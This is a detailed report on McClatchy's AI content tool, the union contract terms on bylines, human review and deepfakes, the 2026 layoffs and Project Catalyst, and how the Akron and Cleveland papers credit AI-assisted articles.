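The new contract lets journalists withhold their bylines from "AI-assisted stories without penalty", according to the union's summary. It also guarantees raises of at least 7 percent over three years.

The byline right in the Pennsylvania contract looks stronger than the one at the Sacramento Bee, where a reporter has to protest in advance. The union's summary mentions no such condition, though the contract may still contain one. Because the right explicitly covers AI-assisted stories, a reporter need not argue that AI use justifies an objection. McClatchy would also find it hard to deny that a particular article was AI-assisted, since the Centre Daily Times had been labeling its rewrites "produced with AI assistance".

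Those labels also included "reporting by" and the reporter's name. The company could argue that the right doesn't cover this because it is a credit for reporting, not a byline. That would be a strange reading, because the journalists organized over the use of their names on these articles.

The words "without penalty" matter because a manager can punish a refusal without mentioning it. The contract allows merit raises on top of the guaranteed ones, and a manager might withhold one from a reporter who refused bylines. The reporter would still have to show that the refusal was the reason.

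The contract also requires at least 30 days' notice of a major technological change. The requirement came too late to cover the introduction of the CSA, which the paper had been using for months. It could apply if McClatchy extended the tool to write first drafts from reporters' notes, as Eric Nelson said the company was trying to do. The union might first have to argue that the change was "major", as the unions with grievances are already doing.

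### Deepfakes and the talks in the Northwest

The Idaho and Washington guilds both belong to the Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild. They bargained jointly but for separate contracts, according to Whatcom News' *Union workers at 5 McClatchy newspapers including Bellingham Herald hold 1-day strike* (2026). The old Washington contract had no clause on AI.

Neither guild wanted to ban AI. Nicole Blanchard, an investigative reporter and union steward at the Idaho Statesman, was one of McClatchy's "AI champions", who try out tools and encourage their colleagues to use them. She told Columbia Journalism Review that she had used AI to compile a list of every guest on a political podcast, but had "not found a whole lot that's super useful".

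Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington guild, said it took months to get the company to discuss AI meaningfully. By December 2025, McClatchy had tentatively agreed to several concessions, which Bryan Clark, the union officer in Idaho, described to The Stranger. The company would label AI content, have people review content generated from journalists' reporting, and not use AI to impersonate journalists. The draft also barred the use of generative AI to gather news, such as through interviews or public records requests.

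The company's wider plans still alarmed union leaders. *McClatchy's Machine Mindset* (Korach, 2026) reported that executives "blindsided" them on a mid-December video call with how aggressively they wanted to use AI. McClatchy had closed its Washington, D.C., bureau and cut dozens of jobs the month before, and the proposal led some to believe the company was preparing to replace journalists.

In January, Columbia Journalism Review reported that McClatchy was refusing to promise not to publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). This seems to contradict the concession on impersonation. Most likely, the unions wanted two separate protections and the press used "deepfake" for both. One would stop McClatchy from copying a reporter's face or voice for photos, podcasts and videos, which TheWrap said the company had fought for the right to do. The other would cover fakes of anyone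 or anything. Clark said the aim was to ban AI material "that a reasonable viewer might confuse for real video, real audio".

The broader ban was difficult to draft because the bargainers did not want to prevent a newspaper from simulating a flood or reconstructing a crime scene. Under Clark's test, a newspaper could publish an obvious animation of water rising over a map but not an invented, lifelike video of a flooded street in Tacoma. By early April the two sides had a tentative agreement that, according to TheWrap, prevented deepfakes.

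### The word "substantially"

The wording on human review was the hardest to settle. The union's draft barred McClatchy from publishing any content created by generative AI unless it was made "at the direction of and with the editorial review of human beings". The digital publisher Ziff Davis had agreed to almost the same sentence with its own union in 2024, according to Nieman Lab. Ziff Davis's version was slightly stricter because it required the human beings to have "editing responsibilities", while the McClatchy draft would have allowed someone from the marketing department to do the review.

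McClatchy wanted to insert the word "substantially," so that the rule covered only content substantially created by AI. Suppose a reporter writes 700 words about a school board meeting, and an AI tool uses the paper's archive to add a 60-word background paragraph that gives the wrong year for the last school closure. AI wrote about 8 percent of the article, so McClatchy could say that AI had not substantially created it and publish the paragraph unchecked. The union might answer that the paragraph is also "content" and that AI created all of it. An arbitrator would have to decide, and the company, not the union, would hold the records of what the tool wrote.

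Other accounts place the word "substantially" differently. NWPB's *McClatchy is using AI generated content on Northwest news sites* (2026) reported a week later that the company would require human review if the AI content "substantially relies" on the work of humans. TheWrap described the tentative agreement in April similarly, but said the content had to rely on a reporter's work. The company may have changed its proposal, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

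The difference is important because the two versions let different articles through:

| Invented example | Union's draft | "Substantially" created by AI | "Substantially relies" on a reporter's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a reporter's story | Review | Review | Review |
| Reporter's story with one AI paragraph from the archive | Review | Probably no review | Review |
| AI article based only on a company's press release | Review | Review | No review |

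The version in the last column has the more worrying gap. A reporter and an editor have already checked the facts behind an AI summary of a news story, but perhaps no journalist has checked a press release. Sherred told NWPB that it was unclear what "the work of humans" meant. If it includes a publicist's work, a press release would qualify.

The CSA rewrites published stories, so its articles would have needed review under any of these versions. McClatchy did not publicly explain why it wanted the word. It might have worried that a rule on "any content" would cover every headline or caption AI suggested, but an editor normally approves those anyway. McClatchy's public AI policy also promised that people would review all work that used AI, and the union was mostly asking the company to make that promise enforceable.

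After ratification, Salish Current reported that the company could not publish anything generated by AI without human review. By that description, the union got what it wanted, and someone would have to check both the school board paragraph and the press release article. But Salish Current was summarizing the contract, and none of the published accounts quotes the final wording. The word "substantially" was still in the sentence in April and could have remained.

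The ratified terms also bar AI from doing union members' work without "direct oversight from union journalists", according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). Peter Talbot, who covers criminal justice for the Tacoma News Tribune, had sometimes learned from an email alert that the paper had published an AI roundup of his stories, such as one on six recent sentencings. Under the union's original draft, an editor could have approved such a roundup without Talbot's knowledge. The new term requires a union journalist to oversee the work, though not necessarily the one who did the reporting.

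### A strike mostly about pay

On May 26, union members at all five papers held a one-day strike, which 93 percent had voted to authorize. They asked readers not to click on links to the papers' websites during the strike. West reported that the guilds had also filed charges with the federal labor board accusing McClatchy of bargaining in bad faith, partly by not sending people with the power to make decisions.

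The strikers' public statements attacked "AI-generated content" and "clickbait", but by then the two sides had made progress on AI and were deadlocked on pay. The union wanted a minimum salary of $53,000 for existing employees, and the company offered $52,000. About a third of the Washington guild's 31 members earned less than $50,000. Sherred complained that McClatchy was "spending money on AI" while saying it could not pay more.

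On June 29 the guilds announced that their members had ratified three-year contracts covering 52 people, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review later dated the ratification to July. The company puts the minimum salary for existing employees at $52,000. Raises over the three years range from 7.2 to 15.5 percent.

How much the strike achieved is uncertain. Salish Current reported that a new offer followed immediately, and Jack Belcher, a reporter at the Bellingham Herald, thought the strike was "impactful". But according to The Stand (2026), the company had already offered 3 percent on ratification and 2 percent in each of the following years. Over three years that compounds to 7.2 percent, the guaranteed minimum in the new contracts. Michael Lycklama, the Idaho guild's chair, said the earlier offer was lower. If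 The Stand's figures are right, the strike can have helped only the members who got more than the minimum. It probably did even less for the AI terms, since the tentative agreement on those was almost two months old.

### Replacement, impersonation and blame

The contracts forbid McClatchy to use AI to replace staff, cut their pay or reduce their hours. This ban is easiest to apply if a manager tells a court reporter that automated roundups will replace their coverage, and much harder to apply if the company lays the reporter off for "strategic" reasons and publishes more roundups a few months later.

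The rule that AI cannot do union members' work without their control may be more useful. To enforce it, the union only has to show what the software is doing now, not why somebody lost a job. Clark relied on this idea after losing his own job in the September layoffs, telling Columbia Journalism Review that the company "cannot replace union work with AI". Sacramento's protection seems weaker. Ariane Lange said that the Bee's contract bars AI from leading "directly" to layoffs, and that the word leaves a lot of room.

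A newspaper can also cut staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The New Republic's contract bars management from filling vacant positions with AI, according to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The published summaries of the Idaho and Washington contracts include no such term, though the rule on union work might have some of the same effect.

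The ban on impersonation would stop McClatchy from having an AI copy of a reporter read the CSA's video scripts. It is less clear whether the ban also covers bylines. A union could argue that putting a reporter's name above sentences the reporter did not write is a kind of impersonation, but most people would probably take the word to mean a face or a voice. Salish Current reported that members in the Northwest had refused to let the company put their bylines on AI rewrites. The summaries of their new contracts do not list a separate right to refuse like the one in State College.

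McClatchy also cannot discipline members for a chatbot's mistakes or make them rely on AI as a source of fact. In Idaho, it cannot make reporters use AI at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026). These terms belong together because it would be unfair to make someone use a tool and then punish them when it fails.

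The difficult case is a reporter who checks an AI article and misses an error, as the Bee's reporters did with the Swalwell story. McClatchy could say it was disciplining the reporter for a careless review, not for the chatbot's mistake. The union would have the better argument, because the contracts require a person to review everything AI generates, so a reviewer will have missed almost every published AI error. If that always counted as the reviewer's own mistake, the protection would hardly ever apply.

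Finally, the contracts oblige McClatchy to tell readers when it uses AI. It can no longer drop the practice at these papers by rewriting a policy page, but exactly what it must disclose depends on wording that the published accounts do not give. Ziff Davis's contract requires a label if AI has helped to "create, curate, or modify, in whole or in part" any content in a publication that carries union members' bylines. A similar rule at McClatchy would require a label on an AI draft even after a reporter had substantially reworked it. A looser rule might allow such a draft to run without a label, as Vetter has suggested.

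Sherred called the AI terms the best in McClatchy's unionized newsrooms and among the best in the country. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept without the full text, and at least one contract goes further. The New Republic's union members may use generative AI to complement their editorial work but not as "a primary tool" for creating it, a limit that would probably rule out the CSA altogether. In Idaho and Washington, the CSA can still write articles as long as people oversee it.

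### The cost of refusing in page views

The Idaho Statesman's reporters had worried in April that refusing bylines on AI articles would put them behind in page views, which their managers track. Suppose two reporters each write ten stories in a month, and each story gets 5,000 views. An editor then uses AI to make a short version of each story, which gets 2,000 views. The reporter who accepts bylines on the AI versions gets 70,000 views, and the one who refuses gets 50,000. If some readers choose the short version instead of the original, the one who refuses falls further behind.

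How much a reporter would lose by refusing the byline depends on how popular the AI articles are. Talbot said the AI roundups in Tacoma tended to get fewer views than his own stories, but the CSA's articles were among McClatchy's most popular in April. Accepting the byline also had a drawback. In East Idaho News' *Idaho Statesman journalists walk off the job over wages, AI concerns*, Noah Daly, who covers Boise's suburbs for the Statesman, said that when the tool makes a mistake, "it's then attributed to the reporter".

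The new contracts only partly remove the pressure. They ban mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, so McClatchy cannot require a reporter to turn out a set number of stories. But the published terms do not stop a manager from comparing reporters' page views, which measure readership rather than output. McClatchy must also consider each employee for a merit raise every year and explain its reasons if it refuses, KNKX reported. A reporter denied a raise because of page views might therefore learn the reason.

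The right in State College to refuse "without penalty" addresses the problem more directly, if an arbitrator would count a poor ranking as a penalty. McClatchy could solve it more simply by leaving AI versions out of reporters' page views, whoever's name is on them.

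## The September layoffs and the plan to rebuild around AI

On September 10, 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized journalists and media workers at 17 publications, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). They included three of the five news reporters at the Centre Daily Times, where journalists had ratified their first contract the month before.

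On the morning of the layoffs, Amber Gaudet of the Charlotte Observer published an investigation, part of a series on a log-cabin company accused of defrauding its customers. Hours later, she and about seven colleagues lost their jobs, according to *The McClatchy Massacre* (LoGiurato, 2026). The state press association had planned to honor her and several of the others at an awards ceremony that day.

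The layoffs sharply reduced coverage of local government. Tacoma no longer has a reporter assigned to city hall, the county government or the schools. Noveck (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* that the Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter and everyone who covered Broward County. The Bradenton Herald, also in Florida, kept one editor and two reporters. McClatchy cut the entire writing staff of El Nuevo Herald, the Miami Herald's Spanish-language sister paper. Salanga (2026) reported in *McClatchy layoffs hurt Spanish-language reporting across the U.S.* that there were cuts at another Spanish-language paper, Vida en el Valle in Fresno.

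### Counting the jobs

McClatchy has not published the total number of layoffs. The union's figure leaves out managers and any layoffs at the company's 13 non-union papers. Adding the five managers laid off in Miami and three editors in Boise brings the known total to about 100. The company has about 30 papers, so if 13 have no union, the layoffs probably reached every unionized paper.

The union put the loss at about 40 percent of its McClatchy members. Noveck, also citing the union, put it at about 30 percent. The first figure implies roughly 225 members before the layoffs, and the second roughly 300. Neither account gives the total membership, so it is unclear which percentage is right.

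The counts of positions cut at the Miami Herald differ but are mostly compatible. Liber (2026), in *Future of journalism in question after Miami Herald layoffs*, reported that McClatchy eliminated 28 jobs there and froze four open positions, for a total of 32. Alvarez (2026), in *Massive Layoffs at Miami Herald and El Nuevo Herald*, relayed the New York Times' count of more than 30 positions, over a third of the editorial staff. Columbia Journalism Review counted 20 union members and five managers, or roughly a quarter of the newsroom. A newsroom of about 95 would fit both fractions, since 32 is just over a third of 95 and 25 is just over a quarter. The other three of the 28 eliminated jobs may have belonged to people who were neither union members nor managers.

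Columbia Journalism Review reported that ten of the Idaho Statesman's 22 guild members had lost their jobs. Mills Rodrigo reported that the paper had lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine. The 22 was probably the entire newsroom, reporters and editors together, because a guild of 22 would still have had 12 members, more than the whole remaining staff. If so, the Statesman lost 59 percent of its staff, about twice the 30 percent that *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) gave on the day of the layoffs as the upper end for papers in Miami, Kentucky and the Pacific Northwest.

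### The company's reasons

Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, told staff in a memo that McClatchy had maintained its spending on local reporters for five years because it believed this would strengthen the business. He wrote that the company had measured the results and could not keep investing "where subscriber interest does not support the investment". According to Patton, management said an internal analysis had found that consumer revenue had fallen 41 percent while spending on local news stayed flat.

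An anonymous "person close to the executive decision-making" told the New York Times that the layoffs were about "business performance in some areas", not AI, Keierleber reported. This is weak evidence by itself. Nobody can question an anonymous source about the decision, and McClatchy had a good reason to deny replacing staff with AI because it had signed contracts that restricted it from doing so.

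The Idaho guild got a more formal answer when it sent McClatchy a request for information. According to Mills Rodrigo, the company replied that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages. US labor law can require an employer that says in bargaining that it can't afford to pay to show the union its finances, so McClatchy had reason to choose its words carefully. But the answer makes it harder to describe the layoffs as forced, because the company apparently could have paid these reporters and chose to spend the money on something else.

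Farmer's memo also described the company as "deeply committed to local journalism" and promised to invest in reporting that was "difficult to replicate". That is hard to reconcile with the layoffs, which included both of the Charlotte Observer's investigative reporters and a Kansas City Star team that covered government accountability. In Tacoma, according to the union, an award-winning investigative reporter "was told that readers didn't care", a remark that fits Farmer's stated test of subscriber interest better than his promise.

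If McClatchy measured that interest by page views under each reporter's name and used them to choose whom to lay off, refusing bylines on articles from the content scaling agent (CSA) could have counted against a reporter, though no published account shows that it did.

### The evidence that AI was a cause

The timing makes people suspicious for good reason. The layoffs came six months after executives introduced the CSA to staff and about four months after the town hall at which they warned reluctant journalists about their jobs. (Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Star Bosses Demand More AI* (2026), a local blog post, places that meeting in May.)

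But McClatchy had also cut dozens of jobs in November 2025, before the CSA reached most of its papers. Other news companies made cuts during the same summer, including USA Today Co., the largest US newspaper chain. And in the spring McClatchy still said it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing. Some of those positions may have been vacant, but it would be odd for the company to boast about them while preparing to replace reporters with software.

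The jobs McClatchy cut are better evidence than the dates. The CSA rewrites published stories and cannot attend a council meeting or persuade a source to talk. When a paper lays off its city hall reporter, the CSA has fewer city hall stories to rewrite. The Statesman went from 18 reporters to eight. If each of those eight writes as much as before, the CSA now has less than half as many Statesman stories to rewrite.

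The Herald's audience team is a more plausible case of replacement by AI. McClatchy cut the whole team and the paper's only video producer. Audience teams usually adapt stories for search engines, newsletters and social media. The CSA can do much of that work and can also write video scripts. McClatchy has not said who or what does this work now. If the CSA does it, some of these employees probably lost their jobs to AI.

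The Herald had already hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee material that AI produced. An anonymous Herald employee told Mills Rodrigo that by July 2026 the person hired was simply reporting on real estate. This is only one job, but it suggests that the paper still needed a reporter more than it needed someone to oversee AI output.

Tony Hunter, McClatchy's chief executive, blamed answer engines and Google's AI summaries for the fall in web traffic. If he was right, other companies' AI also hurt McClatchy's business, and the anonymous source's distinction between AI and "business performance" is too simple. Hunter told staff that Google had forced publishers to take part in the summaries or leave its search results, Straight Arrow reported. McClatchy had filed a federal antitrust suit against Google's parent company in January over online advertising. Hunter has an interest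 in blaming Google, and his equal split of the losses sounds like an estimate.

AI probably contributed to the layoffs by reducing traffic and by giving executives something they preferred to spend money on. There is much less evidence that software took over the work of most of the people who left.

### Why "directly" matters

Ariane Lange says the Sacramento Bee's contract bars AI only from leading "directly" to layoffs, so how much protection it gives depends on that word.

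If the Bee's editors start using the CSA to write newsletters and then lay off the person who used to write them, AI has led directly to a layoff. Now suppose that McClatchy spends heavily on AI tools, revenue falls, and the company lays off a court reporter to balance the budget. The AI spending may have led to the layoff, but a budget decision came in between, and an arbitrator could easily find that the link was indirect. The same would be true if Google's summaries drove away the readers whose subscriptions paid the reporter's salary, and the clause might not apply at all, since the AI would be Google's.

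Most of the ways AI plausibly contributed to the September layoffs are indirect. Farmer's memo would also help the company in a hearing, because it gives declining subscriber interest as the reason. To win, the union would probably need internal documents showing that managers expected AI to do particular people's work.

As summarized publicly, the contracts in Idaho and Washington do not depend on the word "directly". Bryan Clark, the Idaho union officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that if McClatchy used AI to make up for the missing journalists, the union would be "at the arbitration table very quickly". As of early December, no union appears to have publicly announced a grievance or arbitration claiming that AI replaced the laid-off workers.

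The silence does not mean the unions accept the company's explanation. A guild in Idaho cannot complain that software filled the gaps left by the layoffs until it sees that happen. Under a 28-day deadline like Charlotte's, a complaint about the layoffs would have been due in early October. A complaint about AI taking over the work could come later, if the violation began only when the software started doing it.

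### What the business figures measure

The CSA wrote four of McClatchy's five most popular articles in April. Those hits do not show how an average AI article performs, because a newsroom that publishes many quick versions has many chances to produce a hit. They also do not show that the readers came back. McClatchy missed its page-view targets despite those hits, according to What's New in Publishing, and its sites were gaining fewer than 4 million "new known users" a month, down from 15 million a year earlier. "Known" users are usually people a company can recognize, such as registered users, but the executives' definition is not public.

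The $34 million fall in revenue is hard to put in proportion because McClatchy is privately owned and its total revenue is unknown. The fall equals about 11 percent of what Chatham paid for the company in 2020. The figure is for revenue, not profit, and nobody has published how much money the AI articles brought in.

The 41 percent in the September memo is a narrower figure, which Graterol described in *Despidos masivos en McClatchy* as a fall in subscriber revenue. It probably covers the five years of steady investment that Farmer described, which would mean a decline of about 10 percent a year. If local news spending stayed flat in dollars over those years, inflation would have reduced what it could buy, so McClatchy's investment in reporting may have been shrinking well before September.

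### How much of the news is AI-written?

Originality.ai, which makes AI-detection software, estimated that AI wrote up to 20 percent of articles at the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, applied the estimate more broadly to McClatchy's newspapers. The narrower version is safer, and "up to" makes 20 percent a maximum. The figure is also a share of articles, so a 200-word summary counts the same as a long investigation.

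Detectors judge whether software wrote a text from patterns in the wording, and Abu-Fadel noted Nieman Lab's caution that they are imprecise. Even a fairly good detector can get the overall share of AI articles wrong, because there are many more human articles for it to misjudge. Suppose a newspaper publishes 800 articles and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flags 10 percent of the human ones will flag 90 AI articles and 70 human ones. That makes 160 articles, or 20 percent, when the true share is 12.5 percent. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human articles, a reading of 20 percent would mean that AI had written about 21 percent.

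These error rates are invented. The real ones would depend on the kind of article, and a detector might classify an AI draft that a reporter had heavily reworked as either AI or human writing. Counting the papers' own AI disclosures would give a useful minimum, though it would miss articles without one.

### Project Catalyst

On November 6, McClatchy's executives held another virtual town hall. The meeting was off the record, but Keierleber obtained the audio for Nieman Lab. Executives told the staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model and that the company's survival depended on rebuilding around AI.

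Executives said that unique visitors had fallen 39 percent in a year, compared with the 17 percent fall in paid digital subscribers. Unique visitors are the separate browsers and devices that visit a site in a given period, so one person who reads on a phone and a laptop may count twice. The figure is close to the 40 percent fall in traffic that Hunter gave in May, but the two may measure different things, since a site can lose visits without losing visitors. The smaller fall in subscribers is what one would expect if McClatchy mostly lost people who used to arrive through Google, but losing a subscriber costs the company more than losing a casual reader.

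The restructuring plan is called Project Catalyst. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would put AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) into employees' daily work. He said it would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". McClatchy already has about a dozen AI tools, according to Abu-Fadel, including some that predict which subscribers may cancel and others that look for advertisers.

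Dorsey's remark about staying afloat seems to conflict with what the company told the Idaho guild, but the company's debt may explain how both could be true. Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, said that debt payments already took up much of McClatchy's profit, and compared them to a home loan, where you "pay it down or you lose the house". A company in that position can afford its current wages and still look for savings to pay its lenders. Settineri also said that McClatchy had to stabilize its existing business before the AI projects could succeed. This account of the debt comes from Abu-Fadel's article, which the site drafted with AI and which lists the software as author and Abu-Fadel as editor.

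The September layoffs seem unlikely to help stabilize the newspapers. They lower costs immediately, but they also leave subscribers with less local news to pay for. Farmer would presumably answer that the company paid for more local news for five years and still lost subscribers. That is a reasonable objection, but the newspapers might have lost even more subscribers with fewer reporters.

### The role of Trend Hunter

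McClatchy's new projects rely much less on local reporters. The company is launching four websites: Crime Hunter, about true crime; Saltwater South, about life on the southern coast; Camp & Country, about the outdoors; and Student Section, for fans of college sports. They carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content and are "powered by Trend Hunter", the company McClatchy bought in 2024. A new Content Innovation Lab under Patrick Stiegman, a former ESPN executive, will also produce material for the projects.

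Besides its AI reports on consumer trends, Trend Hunter runs an online shop. Its products include a $249 red light cap that supposedly regrows hair and a mushroom coffee that promises "clarity, balance and natural energy". Mills Rodrigo reported that articles on dubious health trends, credited to Trend Hunter's staff, had appeared across McClatchy's newspaper sites, and that the papers' social media accounts had promoted the shop's products. McClatchy can therefore earn money from the same trend twice, from advertising beside an article and from selling the product, so it has a reason to recommend things an independent reporter might question.

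Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington guild, said journalists were left wondering "why we were even invited" to the November meeting. Their main protection against the CSA had been control over their own names, but that does not help much against articles that don't use their work. A Trend Hunter article about hair growth, for example, can run without a Tacoma reporter's byline. The ban on using AI for union members' work may not cover such an article either, unless a guild can show that its members used to write that kind of piece.

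## Akron and Cleveland: two other ways newspapers credit AI work

McClatchy's reporters refused to put their names on AI-written articles. At two Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, which covers nearby Kent and Ravenna, journalists took their names off articles they had written themselves because an AI chatbot was appearing on the same pages. At Cleveland's Plain Dealer, AI drafts articles from reporters' notes, and the articles usually carry the reporters' names.

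### A chatbot beside the article

USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owns the Akron and Kent papers. The company's chatbot, DeeperDive, comes from Taboola, an advertising company that supplies many of the sponsored links around online news articles. When a reader types a question or clicks on a suggested one, DeeperDive writes an answer based on the publisher's articles and shows links to some of them, along with advertisements. It appears on USA Today's homepage and inside articles, according to Straight Arrow's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*.

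Columbia Journalism Review's *Locally Sourced Chum* (2025) asked Taboola's question-answering product, "Is AI good?" The answer referred to USA Today stories as "Article ID 5" and "Article ID 14", and an ad above the links was about a woman who had "manifested" a seven-figure sum and her dream home. Taboola replied that the product was still in beta.

An editor sees a draft from McClatchy's tool before the public does, but DeeperDive writes its answer after a reader asks a question, so normally nobody at the newspaper reads it first.

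### Fourteen days without bylines

On October 28, 2026, the union at the two papers demanded that the company remove union members' names from stories featuring the DeeperDive chatbot. The journalists would withhold their bylines from those stories for 14 days, a period that included the November 3 election, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). They also wanted the company to pause the chatbot and follow its own AI policies. Union members at the company have also protested its use of AI with a coordinated lunch break, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized USA Today Co. workers protest company’s irresponsible use of AI*.

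Tawney Beans, who chairs the Akron unit, said its members had the right to withhold bylines "for reasons of journalistic integrity". That sounds much like the "professional reasons" in the Modesto Bee's contract. USA Today Co. could answer that the chatbot doesn't change a word of the reporter's article, so the article's integrity is intact. The union would presumably reply that readers see a single page with only the reporter's name on it.

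The union's worst example came from October, when it said DeeperDive had replaced the name of a murder suspect with that of the reporter covering the case. It did not name the newspaper or quote the answer. If the account is right, this was a worse mistake than the one in the Sacramento Bee's Swalwell article. Kurt Gessler, a product manager at Taboola, had told Columbia Journalism Review that the answers were reliable because they came only from the publisher's "own, trusted content library". But that library also contains reporters' names. If the chatbot took the name from the byline, withholding bylines might prevent that mistake, though the union did not make this argument.

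The complaint about company policy is strong. The USA TODAY Network, the company's group of newsrooms, "requires human review prior to publication of any AI-assisted or AI-generated content", and editors can hardly do that for a chatbot that answers whatever readers type. Taboola says it checks DeeperDive through "a combination of automated and manual reviews", but checking a sample of answers is different from approving each one before a reader sees it.

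USA Today Co. could argue that the policy covers what its journalists produce, not a chatbot for readers. But the same policy makes journalists responsible for "all published content". If that includes DeeperDive's answers, reporters are responsible for text they have never seen. Otherwise, it is unclear who in the newsroom is responsible for those answers.

Still, withholding a byline is an odd remedy for this problem. Leaving a Bee reporter's name off an AI rewrite keeps readers from thinking the reporter wrote it. In Akron the byline was accurate, and without it readers could not tell who had covered a local race or whom to call about a mistake. The chatbot also stayed on the page and could still use the story. Few readers would think the reporter had written the chatbot's answers, although some might trust the reporter less after reading a bad one.

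The protest makes more sense as pressure on management, like the Washington Post's 2002 byline strike, which was also temporary. The protest's strength would depend on how many journalists took part and how many stories involved the chatbot, but the union gave neither number.

USA Today Co. does not appear to have replied publicly. As of early December, there seems to be no published account of whether the protest lasted the full 14 days or whether the company changed anything. The campaign against DeeperDive continued, and The NewsGuild's *Our communities want news, not AI slop!* asked readers to sign a petition for a pause.

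### Cleveland's AI rewrite desk

Newspapers used to employ rewrite staff who took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into articles. Chris Quinn, editor of the Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com, revived the idea with AI. He advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and hired Joshua Newman in January, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The rewrite desk uses a version of ChatGPT that the paper's owner, Advance Local, provides.

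The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A reporter gathers the facts and types up notes and quotes.
2. The rewrite editor prompts the AI to turn them into a full draft.
3. The editor reviews the draft and sends it back to the reporter.
4. The reporter reviews it a final time before the paper publishes it.

McClatchy has experimented with using AI to write articles from notes, but the Cleveland paper already does this routinely for short, simple stories from the suburban counties of Lorain, Lake and Geauga. The paper had closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade earlier, and its newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71.

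Earlier AI tools had helped create the need for the desk by finding more possible stories than the paper expected, so reporters spent more time typing than ever.

Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters were producing as many stories a week as before and had gained an extra day for reporting. The Washington Post reported that Quinn expected reporters in the three counties to file four stories a day. At 20 stories per five-day week, gaining an eight-hour day would mean saving 24 minutes on each story. That is believable for a short article if checking the draft takes little time. The target is harder to reconcile with Quinn's statement that the goal was not to increase production, unless the reporters were already writing that much.

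### Who gets the byline

The byline usually names only the reporter. If the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release or a meeting transcript, the byline also includes "Advance Local Express Desk". The Washington Post found this shared byline on articles about an ice carving festival, a medical discovery and a pack of dogs that had been killing chickens.

Under the rule, the byline depends on how much reporting the journalist did, regardless of who wrote the sentences. AI may have drafted both a rewritten press release and a story based on a reporter's interviews, but only the rewritten press release is credited to the "Express Desk", and readers would have to know that the desk uses AI to understand what that means.

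Quinn defended this by comparing AI to Microsoft Excel, saying that newspapers never told readers when they had used a spreadsheet. The comparison works for AI that transcribes a meeting or looks for patterns in data, but it is much weaker for AI that writes the article, because readers see the software's own sentences. A spreadsheet also doesn't normally change the numbers a user enters, while Atassi said the AI was most likely to make mistakes in quotes.

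The old rewrite desk is a better precedent for Quinn. If a reporter could fairly have the byline on a story that a colleague wrote from their notes, it isn't obvious why that should change when software writes the story. But the colleague could ask the reporter what a confusing note meant, and shared responsibility for the story. In Cleveland the rewrite editor can still ask the reporter about the notes, and the credit line could name the editor.

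The paper seems to disclose more than Quinn's comparison requires. According to the Washington Post, a note at the bottom of each AI-drafted article says that it "was produced with assistance from AI tools" and that staff reviewed it. Columbia Journalism Review does not mention the note. The Post may have meant only articles with the shared byline, or Quinn may have been objecting to a more prominent label. If every AI-drafted article has the note, readers can learn that AI was used, but only after finishing an article that seemed to be entirely the reporter's work.

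Quinn also writes letters to readers about the system and says most of their responses have been positive. Regular readers of those letters may know more about the Plain Dealer's use of AI than a label could explain, but someone who finds an article through a search engine won't have read them.

### Reporters for and against

The main public supporter among the reporters is Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County. The desk helped turn her notes on the possible repossession of 41 county sheriff's cruisers into a 600-word article. "I still outline the story," she told the Washington Post. "I still decide what the news is and what the tone should be."

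By Rajiv Pant's test of authorship, Drown has a much better claim to her byline than a McClatchy reporter whose story an editor has put through the company's tool. She did the reporting, chose the angle, and approves the final text. She conceded that a story from the desk would not look exactly as if she had written it.

Some of the best evidence for the system is work Drown did without AI writing for her. An AI tool that scans school board transcripts alerted her to overcrowding at a high school. She wrote that story herself, and it led to a longer feature on how growth was straining a small farming community. Atassi also said the desk gave Drown time to sit at kitchen tables with residents worried about a proposed land deal. These are good examples of what a reporter can do with an extra day, but they come from one reporter and her editor.

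Four other current and former journalists told the Post anonymously that AI had hurt the paper's quality and morale. One said the AI stories had few safeguards despite the paper's claims of thorough editing. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story AI drafts. Atassi said that errors do come up but that none had reached publication. Neither side published any error counts. An outsider would have difficulty finding any errors because the notes behind these stories are private, whereas anyone can compare a McClatchy rewrite with the original article.

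Another staff member worried that young journalists would miss out on training. One job applicant had already withdrawn after learning that a reporting fellowship involved filing notes to an AI tool instead of writing. Quinn has suggested giving new graduates the rewrite job so that they can learn what makes a good story. That might teach them to edit, but they would probably learn less about writing from correcting a chatbot's drafts than from writing their own.

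Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, said AI tools struggle to judge which sources are credible, what matters to a community and what a story's main point should be. More careful checking would not solve this problem. Drown says she makes those decisions herself, but a reporter with four stories to file in a day may be tempted to leave more of them to the software. Quinn said the paper was still working out which stories were too complex for the desk.

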